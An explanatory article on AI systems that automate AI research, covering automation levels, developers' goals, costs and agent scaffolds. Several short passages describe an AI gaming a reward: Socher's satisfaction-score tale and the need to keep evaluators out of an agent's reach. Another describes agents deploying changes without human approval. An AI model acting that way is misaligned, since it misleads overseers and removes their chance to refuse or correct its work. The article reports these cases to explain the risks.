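# AI models built to do AI research, and the risks of AI that helps build better AI

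## What is an automated AI researcher?

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that carries out AI research projects with little human direction. Given a broad goal, such as making a model better at mathematics, it would choose an idea, write the code for an experiment, run it, interpret the result and decide what to try next. AI systems in late 2026 do large parts of this work under human supervision. Several developers want to go further, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

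AI research and development covers all the work of making AI systems: choosing ideas, writing code, preparing data, running experiments, analysing results, and training and testing models. It also includes research on making AI safe.

### How developers make a large model

Automated AI researchers run on large language models. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than written by hand. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable.

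Researchers track this stage with the pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in the text. They often convert it into perplexity, which is easier to picture. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

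A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text and not much else. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming problem, the score can simply be whether the code passes its tests. According to Kaplan, models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. This stage can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

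The developer then tests the model to learn what it can do and whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company repeats with every release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the tests for correctness that the original passed.

Real development is messier than this sequence. The research group Epoch AI considered sorting AI research by training stage and decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code occur in every stage.

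### The six phases of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work by what the researcher is doing. It is modelled on O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. One of its tasks, for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks, splitting a task whenever it thought AI might take over the parts at very different times.

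The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. One task of each kind:

- Decide: judge whether a training recipe that worked on a small model deserves a much larger and more expensive run.
- Design: plan the experiment that would settle the question, including what to compare with what.
- Build: write the code for a change to the model's architecture, or put together a new dataset.
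- Run: watch a training run in progress, catch a problem as it emerges and get the run healthy again.
- Analyse: work out whether the results confirm the hypothesis or have some duller cause.
- Communicate: write a memo with the main findings, so that other teams can use them.

AI has advanced unevenly across these phases, as researchers expected. In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight AI researchers and engineers described their work and what they thought AI could take over. All eight expected automation in the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. They thought choosing research directions and interpreting results would be harder to automate, since both require deep reasoning in new situations. Two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude showed much the same pattern. It could match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified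 experiment, but large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

The six phases describe how people do research, which limits their use for measuring AI systems. AI systems that share information in other ways may not need memos. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research, in which case the list would leave out most of what mattered.

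### What sets an automated researcher apart

A coding assistant, such as GitHub's Copilot, works mostly inside the build phase. A programmer asks it for a function and decides what to do with the result. An automated researcher also writes code, but does so to answer a question, and must use the answer to work out what to do next. This requires both a model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a working routine. A model that acts in steps with such tools, and receives the results of each step, is called an agent.

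Narrow optimisers are older than automated AI researchers. The best-known family is AutoML (automated machine learning), which Owen describes as the full automation of well-defined steps, such as selecting a type of model or tuning the settings that govern its training. AutoML needs no human help while it searches, but a person chooses the options it searches and the score it optimises. It cannot detect that the score was the wrong choice, so it does not count as a researcher even though it is fully autonomous on its one task.

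An "AI scientist" for biology or chemistry can run the same cycle of hypothesis and experiment as an automated AI researcher, perhaps on the same underlying model. But an automated AI researcher can produce results such as better training methods, which, unlike a new drug, can make the next AI researcher more capable.

An automated AI researcher need not rewrite itself, as self-improving programs are popularly imagined to do. A language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, and nobody knows how to make a model smarter by editing them by hand. The practical alternative is to help train a different model, the successor. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reported in the German magazine Der Spiegel that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, but that AI had improved small parts of its own software, including code that affects how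 quickly a model trains.

A model that its developer trains and uses mainly for AI research is still general-purpose, because AI research involves many kinds of work. Someone who does all of it has to weigh ideas, write software, keep large clusters of computers running, read statistics and explain the results. A model that can do all this can also do a lot of other office and scientific work. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, led tests of coding, knowledge work, cybersecurity, spatial reasoning and scientific research, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

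### Degrees of automation

Research automation comes in degrees, and Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5. Written as automation levels, AL0 to AL5, the ratings are:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Helps now and then, with lookups or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
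| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

The upper levels are easiest to tell apart with an example. A data pipeline is the chain of programs that collects text, cleans it and delivers it to a training run. Suppose it delivers 10% fewer documents today than it did yesterday.

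At AL3, an engineer suspects the cleaning step and asks the model to compare that step's output on the two days. The model finds that a software update now throws out every page with accented letters, and drafts a fix. The engineer decides whether that explains the whole loss, asks for another change elsewhere, and combines the two changes.

At AL4, the engineer types a single request asking the model to find out why documents have been missing since yesterday and fix the problem. The model traces the fault, writes and tests the repair, and recovers the missing documents. The engineer monitors the work, steps in if it goes wrong, and approves the change before it takes effect.

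At AL5, an agent that monitors the pipeline notices the drop, repairs the fault and deploys the fix without asking anyone for approval. A person may find the change in a log later, or may never learn of it. The move from AL4 to AL5 removes the last point at which someone could have refused the change.

Anthropic describes an incident that is close to AL4. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and few instructions. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging option, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would have taken two to three days of human work.

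Epoch AI concedes its ratings are quite subjective. They also apply to individual tasks, so a company's overall level depends on which tasks it counts and how it weights them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic put the share of its research that Claude "leads" at 26%. By its explanation, quoted in Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, which closely matches AL4.

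### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI helps build the next. In the weak sense, any such help counts, while in the strong sense, a model designs and trains its successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same.

Whether automated AI research already exists depends on whether the term is used in a weak or a strong sense. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the weak kind has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In June 2026, Anthropic defined the strong sense as a system that could fully autonomously design and develop its own successor, and wrote, "We are not there yet."

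Three months later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. This contradicts the earlier statement only if both use the term in the same sense. In December Kaplan wrote of the need to avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight", which he would not need to specify if the term already implied that people had left the process. Elon Musk said in March that each new Grok model "is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated.

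OpenAI has written that "rapid RSI" (recursive self-improvement) is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, which implies that a slower kind is possible. RSI might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven improvement makes progress faster and faster, but neither sense of RSI guarantees one.

Outsiders have trouble learning what these terms describe in practice. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that information about the automation of AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

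One borderline case is a model that writes training data for its successor, such as a million worked solutions to mathematics problems, which the developer filters and uses to train the next model. This is ordinary practice; Owen noted in 2024 that frontier models already incorporated AI-generated data. It meets the weak definition but falls far short of the strong one, because people decided that the successor needed mathematics, which solutions to keep and how to train on them. The model is not an automated researcher either, since it did one task in the build phase and ran no experiment. If the model had itself spotted the weakness in mathematics, written data to repair it, trained a small test model and kept only the data that raised the score, that would be research, even if a person had set the overall goal.

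A model that writes all the code but chooses nothing would sit at AL4 or AL5 for building and near AL0 for deciding. It would again meet the weak definition but not the strong one, and "automated research engineer" would be a fairer name for it than "automated researcher". Anthropic is not far from this situation. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, while people mostly chose the goals.

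People disagree about how much the missing part matters. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, try again), so automating the execution would speed up research considerably even if Claude never acquired good research judgement. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. A system that cannot tell whether its latest change helped may stall after one round. Anthropic and Yang can both be right, since faster research with people still involved doesn't require AI that can keep improving without them.

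### Where the idea came from

Owen traces the discussion back to Alan Turing in 1951. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design still better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument assumes a machine that already outdoes people at everything, but current plans for automated researchers require only a system that is good at AI research.

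In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a precise design called the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine is a program that contains a formal description of its own code, its surroundings and its goal. Part of the program searches for a mathematical proof that a particular rewrite of its code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds a proof, it makes the change. If the formal description is accurate, the proof rules out changes that only look like improvements. Schlak notes that such proofs are hard to construct, which makes the design extremely difficult to use in practice.

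Later researchers mostly gave up on proof and relied on experiment, using a loop of making a change, testing the result, and keeping the change if the score goes up. This is far easier than proof, but it has the weakness that Yang describes, because the loop is only as good as its tests. By 2008 the idea of a sudden runaway had a nickname, "foom".

Recursive self-improvement was long a marginal subject in AI research. In 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop on it. Investors also put more than $650 million within a few months into Recursive Superintelligence, a startup whose founders include the computer scientists Jeff Clune and Richard Socher. The company aims to build an AI that poses its own research questions and learns from solving them.

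## Why would a developer build a model mainly to do AI research?

In July 2026, Recursive Superintelligence, which had about 25 employees, committed roughly $410 million of the $650 million it had raised to a single cloud-computing contract with Amazon. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, explained that the company was "less about headcount and more about agent count" (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). A budget like that makes sense only if computers can do most of the research. Developers also have other reasons for wanting an automated researcher, some stronger than others.

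### Scarce researchers and cheap copies

Few people can do AI research at the highest level. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball cites pay packages in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars as a sign that a shortage of talent limits the leading companies. People also take years to train, whereas a company that has trained a model can run a thousand copies of it if it has enough chips. Ball expected each leading company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with software making up nearly all of it.

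Extra researchers help only if a shortage of researchers was holding progress back. Ball imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small improvements to current methods and 200 look for new methods. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the usual efficiency gain at about 400% a year, meaning that the same compute yields a model four times better. If the company had ten times as many researchers and gains rose in proportion, the figure would be 4,000%. Ball thinks this unlikely, because the human staff were probably already finding most of the practical gains. He also considers gains of 800% and 480%, and a worst case in which the company makes the same discoveries, only sooner.

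Chips are also scarce, and every new idea has to be tested on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) names compute as a constraint that may matter more as others ease. Recursive is now, in effect, short of chips rather than people, and it says the $410 million contract is the smallest of its kind that it will sign.

Copies also share the weaknesses of the original. Ball's main complaint about the models of early 2026 was that they rarely came up with interesting hypotheses, and ten thousand copies of such a model would probably have much the same uninteresting ideas. He suggests giving a brilliant person many automated junior researchers instead. That would make the best human researchers more valuable, at least for a while, so developers would keep bidding for them.

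### Work that a computer can score

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scored attempts, and AI research can supply many of those scores automatically. Software can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a change to a training method lowers the loss. In Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, Socher puts the argument as "AI is code, and AI can code." Recursive's first public results were on easily scored tasks of this kind. According to Amazon, Recursive's system set records on three benchmarks, including a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time.

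In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a more open-ended problem, asking how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

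Automatic scoring can be expensive. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on a Chinese business site, cites a study called RSI Tax in which checking the results accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the total cost. If those figures are typical, using cheap copies of a model reduces only the smaller, remaining share of the cost.

A score can also reward the wrong thing. In *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, Lichtenberg (2026) recounts Socher's cautionary tale about an AI told to raise a company's customer-satisfaction score. The quickest way is to build a million bots that call the service hotline and rate it five out of five. When told that the ratings must come from real customers, the AI gives out a $1,000 gift certificate for every call.

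Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, but Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, told Axios that the real world is "way messier" than a game. Programs can check whether a chess move is legal but not whether a research question was worth asking. Automatic scoring is therefore a good reason to expect models that excel at optimising a given measure, but a much weaker reason to expect research judgement.

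### Gains that reach every later model

A better training method can improve every model a company trains afterwards and every product that runs on those models, whereas a better customer-service assistant improves only one product. Small differences in the rate of improvement therefore compound. At the usual rate, a company's efficiency multiplies by 4 each year, so after three years it is 64 times as efficient. At Ball's cautious figure of 480%, which is only a fifth higher, it is about 111 times as efficient after three years, or 73% ahead of an otherwise identical rival improving at the usual rate.

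This calculation leaves out several problems. Methods that work on small models can fail on large ones, as happened to some extent with the Claude agents' result. The easiest gains may also run out first. And although a developer still benefits from its discoveries after others learn of them, its lead lasts only as long as the methods stay secret. Secrecy is hard to maintain because researchers change employers and rivals can often reconstruct a technique once they know it exists.

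### Why the model stays general

A narrow research tool might be cheaper to train, but it would speed up only part of the work. If a project takes ten working days, four of them spent writing code, a tool that wrote perfect code instantly would still leave six days of planning, running experiments and interpreting results. The project would be at most 1.7 times as fast. To speed it up further, the developer has to automate the other six days of work, which require different skills. Anthropic has already had this problem. When Claude began to produce more code, people's capacity to review it became the new bottleneck.

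The developer can also sell a general model that it uses for research, whereas a specialised research tool could not serve both purposes. Work that makes a model a better research engineer tends to make it a better programmer for customers, and coding is already a large market. Field (2026), who interviewed 25 AI researchers, writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that better programming and AI research are increasingly a top priority at the leading companies, whose coding models improve with every release.

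The best-known example of a model designed to do AI research is fictional. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a company called OpenBrain. Its model, Agent-1, is good at many things, but OpenBrain makes it especially good at AI research to outrun American and Chinese competitors. OpenBrain uses Agent-1 internally, makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI help, and later releases a cheaper version, Agent-1-mini. One drawback of Agent-1's generality is that the training that teaches it to program also makes it a capable hacker. The 50% figure is a guess rather than a measurement, but real companies now describe a similar strategy.

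### The developer as its own customer

Like OpenBrain, a real developer can profit from a research model before releasing it, without sales staff or outside buyers. Secrecy also has commercial value because it keeps rivals from studying or imitating the model. Exploring ChatGPT's *AI Isn't Just Improving* reports that 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep the best research systems for internal use.

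One way to judge whether spending on AI agents pays off is to compare it with what researchers cost. Suppose a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, an invented figure that works out to $4,000 for each of 250 working days. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day in August 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

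Suppose the researcher costs W per day, the agents cost A per day, and the researcher produces s times as much useful output with the agents as without them. The output of a normal day without agents costs W, and the same output costs (W + A)/s with them. The agents save money when (W + A)/s is less than W, which means that s must exceed 1 + A/W.

| Researcher's cost per day | Agents' cost per day | Output needed to break even |
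| --- | --- | --- |
| $4,000 | $600 | 1.15 times |
| $4,000 | $7,000 | 2.75 times |
| $40,000 | $7,000 | 1.18 times |

A researcher who spends $600 a day on agents has to get only 15% more done to cover the cost, while one who spends $7,000 a day has to get nearly three times as much done. The bottom row, for a researcher who costs $10 million a year, shows why heavy use of agents suits the companies with the most expensive staff.

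These figures hold only if the extra output consists of useful results, not just more code, after allowing for the time the researcher spends checking the agents' work.

The company also needs chips to run the extra experiments. If each result needs the same amount of experimental compute with or without agents, and the company can buy as much compute as it likes, this cost is the same either way and doesn't affect the comparison. But if its chips are already busy, new experiments displace other work. OpenAI's chips seem to be busy. When new security rules in August cut the reinforcement-learning compute for its Astra models by 59% in a week, work on other models used about 85% of the compute this freed.

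The cost of the agents is uncertain for the same reason. A developer with idle chips pays less than the list price to run its own agents, but one that turns customers away to run them loses the full list price in revenue.

Anthropic's supervision experiment provides a rough check. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. At the illustrative rate of $4,000 a day each, the two people's week of work would have cost about $40,000, and they scored far lower. The comparison favors the agents because it leaves out the cost of the people who chose the problem and built the scoring. Still, it suggests that the cost of running agents is no longer the main obstacle on a well-posed problem.

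### Pressure from rivals

Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, attributes the race for recursive self-improvement to the belief that the first company or country to achieve it would gain a lead that nobody could close. A developer that believes this has to try, even if it would rather nobody tried.

Anthropic is open about being in roughly this position. It thinks slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But it warns that whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead, and it expects to slow down only if other leading developers verifiably do the same. OpenAI shows a similar tension. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI published its account of faster research on the same September weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory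 safety rules. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, likewise describes companies that warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it.

Competition explains why a company would hurry, but it isn't evidence that the plan will work. The lead it hopes for, one that nobody can close, would require runaway progress and rivals who can't copy its methods. Every side also has commercial motives. Chow notes that critics have dismissed Anthropic's warnings as marketing hype. Socher argues that a pause for everyone would mainly help whoever is ahead, because rivals couldn't overtake it. He may be right, but his own company is still trying to catch up, which gives him a commercial reason to oppose a pause.

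Investors add to the pressure. Huxiu's *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026) reports that startups working on self-improving AI raised more than $3 billion in about six months. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a central developer of the Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion. Discovery Loop, co-founded by former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1 billion. By Huxiu's account, investors fear diminishing returns from ever larger pretraining runs and want an early stake in whatever comes next. They price these companies as if research were the product. As of October, none of the companies had fully automated the cycle of AI improving AI.

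### Benefits beyond AI

Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to other sciences. This is plausible for much of the work, since biologists also form hypotheses, plan fair comparisons and analyse data. Recursive's plan depends on this transfer, because the company wants to automate AI research first and the other sciences afterwards.

The experiments are less transferable. An AI experiment runs inside a computer and often finishes within days. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Ball gives the example of a robot that needs large amounts of data on human perception, which automated AI researchers cannot collect by themselves. An automated AI researcher might therefore speed up the thinking in a field without speeding up the laboratory work.

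OpenAI adds that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, so that more people benefit, and that the same system could do safety research. But a research model will work on whatever its developer assigns, so the safety benefit depends on how much compute the developer gives to safety. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities.

### Who has adopted the aim

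OpenAI has the most specific target. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star", and that Pachocki was imagining "a whole research lab in a data center".

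In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The 2028 researcher is also meant to work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet that target without recursive self-improvement in the strong sense.

Anthropic has set no public date. It delegates a growing share of its research to Claude, and describes full recursive self-improvement as a possible but "not inevitable" result. xAI's Elon Musk said in March that full automation of Grok's development might come by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, the Associated Press reported.

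Recursive aims to build AI that improves itself by analysing its own performance, without human intervention, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). GV, Google's venture-capital arm, and Greycroft led the funding round, which valued the company at $4.65 billion. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested, and both stand to gain if research spending shifts from salaries to computing. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes the company's open-ended architecture as inspired by biological and cultural evolution.

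The company's first model, Flint, is modest compared with this ambition. It is a free coding model that runs on a laptop, released in October 2026. In *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, Constantin (2026) reports that Recursive's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, worked on Flint's data, training recipes, infrastructure and code, and searched for a suitable architecture. A small team of people and agents finished the model in under four months. Flint is good evidence that such a system can contribute to nearly every part of a small model, but it doesn't yet show that Flint, or anything else the Eureka Machine has built, improves the system itself.

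The plan is older than this wave of funding. The American startup Magic, which raised $320 million in August 2024, hoped to automate programming and AI research as a way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. By mid-2026 the idea had become fashionable. The Japanese company Sakana AI had opened an "RSI Lab", and *RSI Is the New AGI* describes companies taking advantage of the subject's sudden prominence.

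Chinese developers have also taken up recursive self-improvement. Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), calls it a critical pathway to AGI, though he warns that it creates new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report by researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies, sets out a five-stage path for AI to improve itself (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*).

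Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If so, they may see self-improvement mainly as an efficient way to make better models.

### The case against

Microsoft has described a different goal, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, calls "humanist superintelligence". He means advanced AI that serves people and stays "within limits", rather than an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. This preference concerns autonomy more than research. Microsoft could automate many experiments and still keep people in charge of the goals, which is close to what OpenAI says it intends for 2028. The two companies would clearly differ only if one of them also let its system choose the goals.

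Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objects to building such AI at all and calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that AI works much faster than people, so the process speeds up as AI does more of it, and that published trends point towards full autonomy. Socher replies that self-improvement is a matter of degree, that it still needs compute, and that his company defines the rewards and environments in which its AI improves. His own story about the customer-satisfaction score weakens the last point, because people defined that reward too and the AI earned it in a way they didn't want. Socher also expects companies to switch off any AI that turns out to be badly misaligned, because it would be worthless to them, though Lichtenberg notes that this assumes they can.

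Another objection is commercial and would apply even if the model posed no danger. Customers pay for products, and many have barely begun to use the models that exist. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if AI stopped improving today. In one of its security projects, a Claude model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and fixing them became the bottleneck. A smarter model would do little for a customer in that position unless it also made the repairs easier. Ball makes the related point that a bystander may barely notice the difference between a car passing at 200 miles per hour and one passing at 300.

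The strength of this objection depends on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic can sell the models they use for research, so money spent on improving the models' coding helps both their sales and their research. Recursive has spent most of its money on compute, and its first model is free.

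## How does an AI system carry out AI research?

A system for automated AI research needs a general-purpose model that proposes changes and writes the code, a scaffold that lets the model act on a computer, and an evaluator that scores the results. Much of the difference between systems is in the scaffold and the evaluator.

### The main parts

Developers use reinforcement learning to make the model good at programming and, increasingly, at machine learning. In a typical machine-learning exercise, the model receives a dataset, writes a program that trains a small model on the data, and earns a reward that depends on the small model's accuracy. These exercises are slow because a training run may take hours, whereas checking ordinary code takes seconds. According to *MLExpert* (2026), a system called SandMLE saves time by using tiny versions of the exercises. MLExpert itself uses real tasks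 and updates the model without waiting for every experiment to finish.

The scaffold runs the model's commands and sends back their output. In *ATTUNE* (2026), a system that speeds up the training of large models, the agent can type commands, launch jobs on a computing cluster, and search the source code of the training software. The scaffold also keeps a record of past runs so the agent can stop and resume.

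The evaluator has to be outside the code that the agent can edit. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by printing a better number. ATTUNE uses fixed checks to reject any setting that would change the training objective, to decide which speed measurements count, and to test the winning setup before anyone uses it.

Several agents can share the work. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) set ten agents to work on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest. Entrants have ten minutes on eight high-end chips to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes. Each agent specialised in one aspect, such as the model's architecture or the order of the training data, and all ten used a shared record of past trials. Together they completed about 18 trials an hour, compared with 2.3 for a single agent.

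After 200 trials, the specialists had lowered the model's loss by 0.73%. Ten agents without specialities lowered it by 0.60%, a single agent by 0.52%, and agents that couldn't see the shared record by only 0.33%. Ning and colleagues ran each arrangement once, so the smaller differences could be luck. Still, access to past results seems to have mattered more than the number of agents.

### One research cycle

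*Athanor* (2026) reproduces part of an agent's log from twelve hours into a project on post-training (the training that follows pretraining). The agent was using reinforcement learning to improve a language model. It had set up a small program to wake it when a result appeared in the training log.

After 25 steps of training, the model's test answers still ran past the length limit as often as before. The agent compared answers from before and after training and found that the tests and the training mostly chose tokens in different ways. A language model can answer "greedily", always taking the most probable next token, or it can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probability. Five of the six tests used greedy answers, which tended to get stuck repeating themselves. Training had used only random ones, so the model was never trained on the kind of answer that was failing.

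This led the agent to hypothesize that training on some greedy answers would cure the repetition. It read the training software's source code and rewrote the part that generates answers, without changing the tests. It also dropped all logic puzzles with more than 16 cells, which left 6,398, and saved its work. Then it started training again, and the next test score would show whether the new version was worth keeping.

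This is much like how a human engineer works, including the shortcut at the end. The agent changed the answers and the puzzles in the same turn, so it couldn't tell from a better score which change had helped. ATTUNE avoids this by testing one change per hypothesis.

### Autoresearch

The simplest complete example is open source and runs on a single graphics chip. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, reduced the whole process to three files. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not touch it. Another holds plain-English instructions, which a person writes. The agent edits only the third, `train.py`, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. The loop runs as follows:

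1. The agent edits `train.py`, for example to change the model's depth or the size of its training steps.
2. The program trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. The scoring code measures the model on text that it hasn't trained on.
4. If the score improved, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. The agent logs the result and starts again.

This gives about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, a form of the pretraining loss, and lower is better:

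bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the probability given to each actual token) ÷ (number of bytes of text)

A byte is eight bits, so a model that scores 1 bit per byte could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes how the text is split into tokens, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

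The fixed time limit makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes. It also favours changes that improve results within five minutes, and the best settings will differ from one chip to another.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an agent run experiments for two days. It ran 700 and found 20 improvements, according to Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026). The successful changes also made a larger model train 11% faster, which is better evidence than the original score because the agent hadn't optimised for it. Dozens of people with hundreds of agents have since worked on the same task and brought the public record down to 0.9372 bits per byte, according to AI Engineer (2026). Recursive's system then reached 0.9109. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* equates that gain with reaching the same loss 1.3 times as fast.

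Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. He is right that a language model can make a wider range of changes, but a person still chose the score, the data and the time limit, as in AutoML.

### Tree search

Autoresearch follows a single path, and an edit that makes things slightly worse is gone even if it would have led somewhere good. AIDE, from the company Weco AI, keeps every attempt in a tree. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe each node as a complete program with its score, and each branch as an attempt to improve on the program above it. A fixed rule picks the next step:

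- If the tree has too few starting programs, the model drafts a new one.
- If a program is broken and hasn't used up its allowance of repairs, the model debugs it.
- Otherwise, the model makes one small change to the best working program.

The model writes the code but doesn't choose which earlier attempt to build on. Its input includes a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which would eventually be too long to fit. Each new attempt, or node, requires one real run, and runs are expensive, so *MLE-World* (2026) adds a model that predicts how an experiment will turn out.

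In February 2024, AIDE, using GPT-4 Turbo, beat 51% of human entrants on average across 16 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, while a leading AutoML product beat 35%. Later that year it won medals in 16.9% of the competitions in MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of 75 Kaggle competitions. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that by February 2026 the best system was winning medals in 64.4% of them.

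It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from better models and how much from better scaffolds. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) raises this problem about research systems in general. *MARS* (2026) provides a partial answer by running two scaffolds with the same two models on MLE-bench tasks. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro raised AIDE's medal rate only from 15.6% to 17.8%. The same change raised the rate for AIRA-dojo, a newer tree-search scaffold, from 20.0% to 31.1%. A better model may therefore bring little benefit inside an old scaffold.

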